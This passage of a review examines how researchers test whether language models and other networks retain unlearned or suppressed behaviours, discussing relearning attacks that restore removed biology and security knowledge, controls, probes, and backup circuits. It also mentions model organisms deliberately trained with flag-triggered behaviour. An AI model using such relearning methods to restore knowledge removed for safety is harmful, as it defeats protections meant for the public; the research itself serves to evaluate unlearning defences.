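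General repair is harder to spot because it can look like the recovery of hidden knowledge. In another of Ataee and Triantafillou's models, a version of Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent had cut accuracy on subjects the model was not meant to forget from 0.604 to 0.263. Relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 0.165, but it also raised accuracy on the other subjects to 0.545. The model regained about 83% of its lost accuracy on the other subjects and only about 55% on the forgotten ones, so relearning mostly repaired general damage.

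Repair is still evidence that some of the model's knowledge survived, since a little text about biology and computer security could hardly have taught it everything else it could answer again. But it gives no reason to think that unlearning had hidden the forgotten subjects in particular. The RMU model in the table gives much better evidence of that, because its biology score more than doubled while its score on other subjects did not change.

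Further training may simply teach the behaviour afresh, which is why the savings calculation needs the never-trained control.

A network's output can also become stronger without becoming more accurate. For example, when Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU, B's output began to respond more to A than to B. Comparisons between words have a similar weakness. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied how language models learn to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The usual measure is the logit difference between the two names, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 2 for Mary, 4 for John and 1 for Alice, who is not in the sentence, so the difference between Mary and John is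 −2. If an intervention lowers John to 1 and raises Alice to 3, the difference becomes +1, which looks like success, but the model now prefers Alice.

Dahiya and Blondin therefore also computed a three-name margin, the logit of the right name minus the larger of the other two. In the example, it only improves from −2 to −1. In their main experiment, they replaced the output of selected attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in a text to another) with an average. This improved the logit difference in all four models they tested. The three-name margin also improved in all four, but by more than the margin of error in only two.

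### Comparison networks

A never-trained control is a network that was not trained on the behaviour but otherwise matches the suppressed one. Without this control, even very fast recovery is hard to interpret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small transformer on ordinary text mixed with a sentence that contained an invented secret. They edited its weights in four places and then trained each version on the secret. The edited networks took one to three steps to give the secret a probability above 0.90.

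Rupa and Andy did not run a never-trained network through this test, so it isn't clear whether relearning in three steps shows any savings. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, found that a language model with 1.5 billion weights needed a median of about four updates to learn an invented fact. The model, facts and threshold differed from Rupa and Andy's, so this figure can't replace the missing control, but it makes three steps look less impressive.

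The experiment did include an unsuppressed network, which shows what the further training does when there is nothing to bring back. That network needed two steps, even though it could already recite the secret almost perfectly and an ideal measure would have given zero. Of the four edited networks, one was a step faster than the unedited one, one was equal and two were a step slower. Differences that small are probably within the error of the test. The align-then-unlearn model in the table also acts as a control, though unintentionally. Its biology score rose by 0.007 during relearning, which is roughly what the training adds to a model that has lost nothing. The RMU model's gain was about fifty times larger.

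A sham intervention disturbs the network as much as the real one but without aiming at the behaviour. Early in training, the language model Pythia-160M prefers John in sentences like the one above and picks the right name only 32% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin replaced its activations at the second "John" with activations from a sentence that had Alice in that place. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.200, so on average the model preferred Mary. Replacing the same activations with random numbers of the same overall size raised the difference to +0.167, almost as far. The model did better because the original activations were gone, and it made little difference whether information about Alice or random numbers replaced them.

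A sham control in a recovery experiment could add random noise to the weights, equal in total size to the change from suppression, or remove the same number of neurons at random. If the network loses and regains its behaviour in much the same way after the sham, the recovery curve reflects how networks recover from damage and is not evidence about the particular mechanism the researcher meant to suppress.

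### Comparison data and settings

Training on data that omit the behaviour, like the cookery recipes, is another guard against new learning. In Rupa and Andy's small network, the secret came back within three steps when the training data contained it. After 50 steps on background text without the secret, the edited network still gave it a probability below 0.0026, and a network with random initial weights stayed below 0.016.

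It can be hard to tell what information a dataset leaves out. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a language model unlearn ten of these authors and tested it by giving an author's birthplace and date of birth and asking for the full name. They then compared further training on two sets of questions. One asked about other details of the ten forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test questions.

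Training on the second set restored the forgotten names far more consistently, although none of those names appeared in it. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the second set restored names within a few updates, while the first restored nothing even after long training, although its questions mentioned the forgotten authors by name. The authors were invented, so no one could work out their names from those of other authors, and the names must have survived in the weights.

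Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to sentence form. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical text), the second set scored 0.45 for similarity to the test questions and the first scored 0.23. Training on text of similar form also changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers. Unlearning may have partly taught the model not to answer questions worded in a certain way, and the second set may have taught it to answer them again. Paraphrasing the questions into varied forms before unlearning made the names harder to bring back, which supports this explanation. Researchers who want data that omit the behaviour should therefore check the wording of the data as well as the subject. In the rhyming experiment, recipes laid out in short lines like verse might restore rhymes for the same reason.

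Earlier work had pointed to the subject of the data as the main cause of recovery. Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the comparison behind that claim. It measured recovery after one pass through each data set, so larger sets gave the model more updates, and it missed peaks in the middle of training. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For questions about the *Harry Potter* books, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text did about as well. However, the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and this bias grows with the number of tests, so controls need the same number of tests and the same rule for picking the best score.

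The size of each update matters as much as the number of updates. One set of experiments tested this on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave in some unwanted way so that they can study it. In a harmless example, a large Qwen model follows an instruction to mention elephants if a flag in the prompt is 0 and cats if it is 1. The researchers fine-tuned it only on prompts with the flag at 0 and answers about elephants, so no training example contradicted the instruction. They then checked whether it still mentioned cats when the flag was 1.

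Training at a high learning rate removed the cat behaviour. In several settings, a rate ten times lower failed to remove it even with more than sixty times as many steps, although one might expect about ten times as many to be enough. A researcher who tried only the lower rate would therefore have concluded that the behaviour was very hard to remove. The high rate often damaged the model's general abilities, but brief training on a few dozen examples usually restored most of them, which suggests that the damage was itself a shallow form of suppression.

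Recovery also depends on the learning rate. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), recovery was negligible at the lowest learning rate for every unlearning method tested. At rates two to ten times higher, the methods differed clearly in how much of the forgotten text came back. The researchers also tried five optimiser settings, which vary how the training algorithm turns gradients into weight changes, and three of them restored almost nothing. All five used the same learning rate, but optimisers differ in the rate they need, so some of those failures may reflect an unsuitable rate. A network that looks robust at one setting may look that way only because the training was too weak to change it. The only way to find out is to test a range of learning rates and durations. The controls need the same range, because a rate that speeds up relearning may speed up new learning just as much.

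Repeating the whole experiment with several random seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. The seed determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the training data. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine further training runs of Pythia-160M, which varied in either initial weights or data order. Accuracy fell below 50% in all of them, so the early preference for the wrong name was not specific to one run. In the experiments with model organisms, ten runs of the same setting took such different numbers of steps that the researchers allowed for an error of a factor of four in either direction, a margin that would undermine many claims about fast relearning.

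Seeds also limit how closely two networks can match. Zhou planned to compare models with different histories only once their behaviour was nearly identical, meaning that the probabilities they gave to possible answers were at most 0.03 apart. But two models with the same history and different seeds were 0.040 apart. Further training was unlikely to bring models with different histories closer than that, so the planned test could not have worked.

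### Probes need a baseline too

Researchers often add a probe to a recovery experiment. They argue that if the probe can read the behaviour off the activations after suppression, the network must have kept a representation of it. But on a yes-or-no question, a probe of an untrained network can score much higher than the 50% expected from guessing, so 50% is too low a baseline.

The abstract of *Detection Without Suppression* reports that Pythia-160M, again in the period when it prefers the wrong name, chose the right name 41% of the time. A linear probe on its activations at the second "John" could tell with 99% accuracy that the name was a repeat, but the same kind of probe reached about 89% when the network had only its random initial weights. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to detect the repeat and fails to use that information. Even random weights mix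 traces of earlier words into the activations at later positions, and a probe that can draw on hundreds of activation values can often pick out the trace it needs.

Training therefore added about 10 of the 49 points by which the probe beat guessing. This is a real gain, since it cut the probe's errors from roughly 11% to 1%. But the high score did not show what the rest of the model did with the information. When the researchers replaced the activations at the second "John" with activations for a name that was not a repeat, the logit difference improved by 0.94 during the bad period. After the model had learned the task, the same replacement made it worse by 4.13.

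A randomly initialised network is a useful baseline because it is easy to test, but it should be compared with the trained network layer by layer. Rupa and Andy trained a probe to distinguish passages that Pythia-70M had memorised, mostly software licences, from paraphrases it had not memorised, and tested the probe on a passage not used to train it. They then subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that separated two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The difference averaged 0.323 across layers in the trained network and 0.188 in a randomly initialised one, so the architecture alone accounted for nearly three fifths of the effect. In the last layer, however, the difference was 0.241 in the trained network and −0.042 in the random one.

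A network trained normally without the behaviour is a stricter baseline. For a version of their small network with nine secrets, Rupa and Andy trained a second, clean network on the same prompts but with fresh random endings each time, so it had no secrets to memorise. A probe for memorised prompts still scored 0.661 in the clean network's best layer. Compared with that baseline, the probe scored 0.922 in a network that had memorised the secrets and then learned to imitate the clean one.

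A probe can also score far below chance, which is easy to mistake for successful deletion. One of Rupa and Andy's own unlearning methods reduced a probe's accuracy in the deepest layer of Pythia-70M to 0.000. Reversing the probe's predictions gives 1.000, so the information was still there, with the labels swapped. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy. This raises the baseline, because a probe that guesses at random on seven passages then averages 0.656 rather than 0.5.

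### Savings on a single fact

Most of these controls test whether a network relearns faster than it should. Zhou tested what explains the extra speed. A model that relearns an invented fact quickly might have retained the fact itself, or only a familiarity with the names in it, the possible answers or the style of the question. To separate these explanations, Zhou gave Qwen2.5-1.5B three different training histories.

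Each fact links an invented name to an answer through a relation, and Zhou calls the link a binding. In the first history the model learns the correct binding, for example that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In the second, the training text mentions Myrorak's registry code and gives zoridium as the element of something else, so both words appear but are never linked. In the third, the model learns a wrong answer, that Myrorak's element is queltrium. Zhou rotated each of 192 test facts through all three histories, then trained all the models on the same long series of new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones. Each model then relearned each fact in a separate short run from two sentences that stated it.

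The measure has to allow for the fact that the models start from different places. Zhou computed the log-odds of the right answer against the seven other possible answers for that relation, which keeps out any gain in the style of the reply. The savings are the difference between the gains:

savings = (gain in log-odds with the fact in the history) − (gain without it)

For example, if the log-odds for the learned fact rise from 0.4 to 2.0 and those for the control rise from 0 to 1.4, the gains are 1.6 and 1.4 and the savings are 0.2. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.6, but 0.4 of that difference existed before relearning. Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, because with more training every model gets close to the maximum and the differences vanish.

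Savings averaged 0.177 and were positive in all three seeds. An earlier encounter with the fact multiplied the improvement in odds by about 1.2. The models with the wrong answer in their history did no better than the control (a difference of −0.002), so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element did not help by itself. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the memory of queltrium may have cancelled a benefit from practice.

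Forgetting was also incomplete. When relearning began, the models that had learned the facts still led by about 0.4 in log-odds, more than twice the savings. Subtracting each model's starting score removes this lead, but models that start higher might also learn at a different rate. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this in two ways, but both adjustments depend on comparing facts with similar starting scores, and there may have been too few of those. A harsher treatment brought the models almost level, but only by reducing them both to guessing and ruining their general ability to predict text. Zhou discarded it because savings in such damaged models would be uninformative.

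Earlier learning saved only about 0.7 of the roughly four updates needed to learn a new fact, or 18%. In a repeat, the three seeds gave log-odds savings of 0.239, 0.189 and 0.081, and the last was too uncertain to tell apart from zero. The experiment covered one small model, and the facts faded because the model went on learning other things. Deliberate suppression targets particular facts, and might leave either more or less of the learning behind.

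## The case that recovery reveals a retained representation

Zhou's models relearned an invented fact slightly faster if they had learned it before, and the obvious explanation is that they had kept part of it. Zhou did not try to establish what they had kept or where. To get from faster relearning to a retained representation, one that is still present and usable after suppression, a researcher needs an argument with four premises:

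1. After suppression, the behaviour was absent.
2. Further training brought it back faster or more fully than the same training produced it in a never-trained control.
3. The further training did not supply the content that came back.
4. A retained representation explains the return better than its rivals do.

Researchers can check for absence, savings and missing content with behavioural tests and carefully chosen data, but comparing explanations is harder. The network may have kept only a related skill that makes the old one easy to learn, or it may have kept information in its weights that no longer shows up in its activity. The latter is a kind of retention but not yet a representation.

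Zhou's experiment has two weaknesses. The learned facts never quite faded, so they were not truly absent before they recovered, and the relearning text stated each fact outright, so it could have supplied the missing content. One observation avoids the second weakness. While the models trained on about 3,000 new facts, the lead of the learned facts over the control shrank to about 0.4 in log-odds around step 100, then rose back above 1 by step 250. No training example had repeated the old facts, and any repair that helped the learned facts and the control equally would not have changed the lead.

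### Wrappers around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues gave the retention account its best-known form in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They argued that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing skill in place and adds a small transformation, or "wrapper", on top. They tested this on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) whose skills they could specify in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program directly into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings of letters from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols at random until only letters remain.

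In one task the network learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the most uneven version, 99.9% of the questions were about the letter *a* and 0.1% about the letter *b*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps to count only *b*, on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. It seems to have done this, because it scored well on strings with the pattern and badly on strings without it, though its accuracy when asked to count *a* collapsed.

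If the network still computed the old count, undoing the last step should bring it back. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* but impaired the ability to count *b*. Jain and colleagues had picked those neurons for their effect on counting *a*, but deleting so few neurons is very unlikely to teach a network to count. A linear probe could also read the number of *a*s from the activity of the intermediate layers.

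They then used what they called reverse fine-tuning, training the network to count *a* again. It recovered in about 3,000 steps, or in 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been more common in the original training. A comparison network that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn *a*, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. Recovery took about a third fewer steps than this in the hardest case and at least 78% fewer in the others. Because reverse fine-tuning trained the missing ability directly, the pruning result is better evidence that the network had retained it.

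The old skill did not always survive fine-tuning. In the compiled networks, Jain and colleagues could see which letters the network used to produce its count. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, it still used *a*. It stopped using *a* when they fine-tuned at a higher rate on strings in which the two counts were unrelated. So fine-tuning probably produces a wrapper when the old skill still helps with the new task or when training takes small steps. When neither condition holds, fine-tuning can change the mechanism itself.

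Jain and colleagues also tested small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple English stories. The models learned to include features such as a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning then taught them to leave twists out. Four of the six suppressed models fail the test of absence, since 31% to 69% of their stories still had a twist before any reverse fine-tuning. The other two, both produced by a procedure called randomisation, had fallen to the level of a control model that saw no twists in its original training. The table shows the share of stories with a twist as these two models and the control were trained to write them.

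| Model | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, first run | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, second run | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both suppressed models led the control after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. Nearly all the percentages for the seven models are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories. If so, the lead of 44% over 31% at 30 steps is a difference of two stories. The gap at 300 steps is wider and appears in both runs.

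### A grammar with half its rules deleted

A wrapper experiment shows that a skill can survive suppression, but it doesn't show for how long. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a skill survives in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using a grammar whose rules they knew completely. The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols, replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for four levels, until there are sixteen tokens. Each symbol can become any of six pairs, and no pair belongs to two symbols, so every sequence has exactly one tree of symbols above it. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are synonyms. What follows depends on the symbol, not on which pair expresses it, so a network that predicts well should treat synonyms alike.

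Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the remaining pairs. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted pairs.

The researchers tracked the behaviour by having the network write sequences and counting how often it used a deleted pair. The share fell from about half to near zero and stayed low, falling first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the top. They tracked the representation by replacing one permitted pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and comparing the network's activity on the two versions just before it predicted the last token. A score of 1 means the activity matched. The score stayed close to 1 long after the network had stopped writing deleted pairs, and began to fall only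 after orders of magnitude more steps.

When a sequence contained deleted pairs early on but had a permitted ending, the network still predicted the ending almost as well as possible until the similarity score began to fall. A linear probe trained to identify symbols from permitted pairs also recognised them in deleted pairs. The network could therefore still use the deleted rules to interpret input, though it no longer used them to generate output, which fits the definition of a retained representation.

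Even when Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence with deleted pairs in it, nearly every pair it wrote within the second half was permitted. Much later in fine-tuning, deleted rules became more common again at the top level, where the two halves join, because the network could no longer identify the symbol above the first half. It chose endings without regard to that symbol, and some of them formed a deleted rule by chance, so the increase was not a recovery of the behaviour.

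The learning rate η affects the two losses differently. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so that every update moves a weight by roughly η. If the updates keep pushing a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps, and covering a distance *D* takes

*t* = *D*/η

If the updates point up or down at random, they largely cancel, and the typical distance is only η√*t*. Covering the same distance then takes

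*t* = (*D*/η)²

At a learning rate of η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps if they all go in the same direction, or about 10,000 if their directions are random. With η ten times smaller, it takes 1,000 steps or about a million.

Fine-tuning steadily pushes the network to stop writing deleted pairs. Luo and colleagues proposed that it does not push the representation in either direction, so only accumulated noise degrades it. They repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates η spanning a tenfold range. As predicted, the time to suppress the behaviour varied as 1/η and the time to lose the representation as 1/η². They also changed the loss to ignore any token the network already gave a very low probability, which removed the pressure against deleted pairs once they were suppressed. The representation decayed on the same schedule as before.

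The dependence on the square of the learning rate may help explain the earlier experiment with the elephant and cat instruction, where a learning rate ten times lower failed to remove the cat behaviour even with more than sixty times as many steps. If removal there depended on accumulated noise, it would have needed about a hundred times as many steps. This is a conjecture, since the two experiments used very different models and training.

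Luo and colleagues also retrained the network on the full grammar from various points in the fine-tuning, and compared it with a network that started from random weights. When retraining began between the fast loss and the slow one, the network relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than the random network learned them. When it began after the slow loss, only the top level kept this advantage. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new network learns it within a few steps, while the fine-tuned one first had to undo its suppression.

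This comparison used a single random seed, and its control was a network with random weights, which has to learn the permitted rules as well as the deleted ones. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from rules that fine-tuning never removed. Using a network trained only on the permitted rules as the control would separate that effect from any advantage in relearning the deleted rules.

Luo and colleagues included a control of this kind when they repeated the experiment with natural language. A transformer with 34 million weights learned to write passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, and was then trained on English alone. It almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its processing of French held up until about step 100, judged by whether its activity still distinguished French sentences from shuffled ones.

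The network then resumed training on mixed text. Starting from step 100, it regained its original level in French almost at once. Starting from step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as long as a model that had only ever seen English. That English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights, so comparison with a random network would have overstated how much the earlier French training sped up relearning. A network trained on English and Turkish, which has a very different syntax, also lost the behaviour before the representation. In larger models that write computer code, fine-tuned on a single formatting style, the delay between losing the behaviour and losing the representation appeared only in some cases.

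### Recovering what nobody retrained

In all of these relearning tests, the further training contained the behaviour that came back. Held-out recovery avoids this problem because the researcher tests only items that the further training left out. For a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, researchers can calculate how much should return.

Suppose the network has a list *w* of *n* weights and outputs *w*·*x* for an input *x*. It perfectly learns *n*₁ + *n*₂ random associations, where *n*₁ + *n*₂ ≤ *n*. Suppression then adds a random displacement *v* to the weights. This changes the output for an input *x* by *v*·*x*, so the squared error is (*v*·*x*)².

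The researcher retrains the network on *n*₂ of the associations. The gradient of the squared error on each association is a multiple of its input, so training can move the weights only along combinations of the *n*₂ inputs. Training stops when the error on all *n*₂ associations is zero, so the remaining displacement, *v′*, is orthogonal to each of their inputs. Relearning has therefore removed the part of *v* in the *n*₂-dimensional space spanned by those inputs and left the rest unchanged.

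A random displacement has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in each of the *n* dimensions, so

average |*v′*|² = (1 − *n*₂/*n*) |*v*|²

The random input of a held-out association is equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected squared error on that association is proportional to the squared length of the displacement and also falls by the fraction *n*₂/*n*. If the network has 100 weights and relearns 50 of 100 associations, the expected error on the other 50 halves. If it relearns 90, the expected error on the other ten falls by 90%.

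In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved that relearning some forgotten associations tends to improve the others, and their simulations of networks with 2 and 100 weights agreed. With two weights, relearning one association improves the other with probability 0.68. That probability approaches 1 as the network grows, provided the numbers of relearned and held-out associations grow in proportion to it. They also proved that training on new associations instead of the old ones gives a smaller expected improvement. Some studies have found a similar effect in people, though others have not. In one, volunteers learned the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard and then forgot some of them. Relearning a few brought back others they had not practised.

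As in Hinton and Plaut's account, the effect arises because each association is spread over all the weights. Held-out recovery is therefore evidence of distributed storage, not of a module for the behaviour.

The effect is smaller when the network has spare weights, so relearning 90 associations in a network with 1,000 weights reduces the error on the others by only 9%. The result also assumes that the associations are unrelated, as in any held-out test, and that the suppression moves the weights in a random direction.

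When suppression shrinks the weights instead, the effect reverses. Suppose it multiplies every weight by *r*, which is less than 1. If the right answer to a held-out question is *d*, the network now gives *rd*, and the squared error is (1 − *r*)²*d*². Relearning restores in full the part of the weights that the *n*₂ practised associations determine, and leaves the rest shrunk. If the restored part contributes *c* to the held-out answer, the network gives *c* + *r*(*d* − *c*), and the error is (1 − *r*)(*d* − *c*). Because the associations are random, *c* is as likely to have the opposite sign to *d* as the same sign, so the average squared error is

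(1 − *r*)²(*d*² + *c*²)

Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that if every weight shrinks to a fraction *r* of its original value, relearning one set of associations raises the error on the other set in proportion to (1 − *r*)². They confirmed this in simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations. Halving every weight produces an average squared error of 0.25 per association, and relearning one set then raises the error on the other to about 0.5. Halving the weights destroys no information, since doubling them would restore every answer. A network can therefore fail a test of held-out recovery while retaining all the information.

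Deliberate suppression is neither random nor uniform. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the weights of networks that had learned to identify logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause and found that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring it back. When they compared the changes in each neuron's weights, they found that fine-tuning consistently moved the weights along the same line as the erasure, which random drift would not do. They suggest that the clauses share features, so training on one moves the weights back towards values that also suit another. This resembles the linear network, except that the damage here has a particular direction.

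### Held-out facts in a language model

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied the held-out design to unlearning. Under their strict definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the mutual information between the final weights and the answer the model originally learned is zero. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model would have learned different weights. Unlearning has removed the date only if the final weights give no clue as to which year the model originally learned.

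Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with facts chosen so that knowing one does not help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the remaining 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

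Their main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts Llama 3 8B learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods they tested (gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer). That figure is for unlearned models that had lost little of their other knowledge, and it covers only unlearning methods from 2024.

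The recovery rate is higher than the recovery fraction because it includes the answers a model would get right by guessing, which is a quarter of them when there are four choices. For example, if the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one scores 70.4% after retraining, the recovery rate is 70.4/80, or 88%. The recovery fraction subtracts the 25% guessing level from both scores, which gives (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 83%. The correction is small here, but at low recovery rates it changes the conclusion.

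Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented birth years for invented people, to be certain that no fact gave away another. Retraining a model that had never learned these years brought its accuracy on the held-out ones to 31.2% at best, close to guessing. After gradient difference or random incorrect answer, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is hardly better than the model that had never learned the years, so these two methods may have removed most of them. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which would make them easier to remove. Experiments on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

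To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a case in which they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, which cut accuracy to 35%. Retraining on some of the facts brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each one were suppressed in a different place in the model, because reversing the suppression of one would not restore the others.

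The linear formula cannot account for recovery on this scale. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion weights, so with 628 retrained facts *n*₂/*n* is less than one ten-millionth. Real facts are not random inputs, and the formula surely understates how much they overlap. But the more likely reason for the recovery is that unlearning hides many facts in a similar way, so making some accessible again does the same for the rest. The test was designed to exploit this. Yoon and colleagues reported that questions with the same wording restored names that questions about the same authors did not, which would fit this explanation. Held-out recovery in a language model may therefore be better evidence of how the suppression worked than of how the model stores facts.

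### Traces that behaviour does not show

Networks with different training histories can behave alike and still differ inside. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

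Mutlu used centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, to compare the activity of the matched networks. The average similarity was 0.861, and the two networks disagreed on about 3% of the images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the similarity was still only 0.810 after 50,000 shared updates.

These figures need a baseline, since two networks trained on the same task order with differently shuffled data would also differ somewhat. A lasting difference is also not necessarily a memory of anything in particular. When Mutlu trained new linear readouts on the two networks' activity, with 500 examples per digit, their accuracies were equivalent to within half a percentage point, so neither network had kept knowledge of the digits that the other lacked. Replacing the ReLU with a version that lets inactive units keep learning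 reduced the difference in all five pairs tested. Part of the trace may therefore consist of units that stopped learning, which could change how fast a network learns without preserving any content.

A trace in the weights can affect relearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned model behaves like it but relearns the lost skill substantially more slowly. Since the two behave alike, the unlearned model's faster relearning must depend on something in its weights. Showing that this is a representation of the behaviour requires intervening on the network's activations.

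The arm-control networks in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* come closest to this. Learning to cope with the sideways force shifted their average activity and rotated the pattern of activity that predicted the hand's upcoming push. The long stretch without the force undid nearly all of the rotation, but the shift lasted. When the researchers pushed the activity along the direction of the shift, the muscle commands before the movement hardly changed. That would explain how the shift survived, because practice without the force would do little to remove something that barely affected the output. Samanta and colleagues found the opposite in their autoencoders, where B's hidden activity disturbed the other outputs and training wore it away.

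Network size also affected savings. About 80% of networks with 256 units showed them, while with fewer than 32 units the figure could drop almost to chance. In Stone and Jupp's linear networks, by contrast, spare weights reduced recovery. The two results are compatible because held-out recovery depends on the associations overlapping, so that practising one helps another, whereas savings after washout depend on the old learning not interfering with the new, and a larger network has more room to keep the two separate.

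## Recovery through a different internal route

In the arm-control networks, part of the savings came from the same shift in activity that the first round of practice had produced. Few recovery experiments check whether a returning behaviour relies on the same activity as before, so it may come from somewhere else in the network. Suppose the rhyming model rhymes using activity along one direction, and the researcher blocks that direction throughout further training. If the model starts rhyming again, it must be doing so without that direction.

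The rhymes could then have three origins. The model may contain a backup that takes over as soon as the main mechanism fails, with no training. Further training may recruit something the model already contained but never used for rhyming, such as information about which words sound alike, by connecting it to the output. Or training may build a new mechanism from scratch. Researchers can usually detect a backup early, because suppression fails or only partly works. Recruitment and construction can produce identical behaviour curves, so to tell them apart a researcher has to search the suppressed network for parts of the new mechanism before training it further.

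### Backups that work at once

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied backups in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer should disrupt the later layers that use its output.

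Later layers were compensating. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of layer 18, the attention in layer 20 added more to the right answer's logit than before. Some late layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without it.

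A toy model from the same paper shows how a backup misleads anyone who judges components by removing them one at a time. One component copies an input *u* to the output. A second outputs zero while the first is working and *u* when it is not. Removing either one leaves the output at *u*, so each looks unnecessary. Only removing both shows that the network needs at least one of them.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models and measured the effect on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied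 greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head raised the logit.

Part of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final activations by a factor proportional to their overall size. Removing a head often makes them smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. If *S* is the factor before removal and *S′* the factor after,

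change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.51 − 0.2 = 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair.

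*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the real backups. Its main test case was GPT-2 Small completing the sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads contribute most to writing the right name, but removing them changes the model's preference for Mary over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads. Removing these along with the main three does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added together.

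The method measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them:

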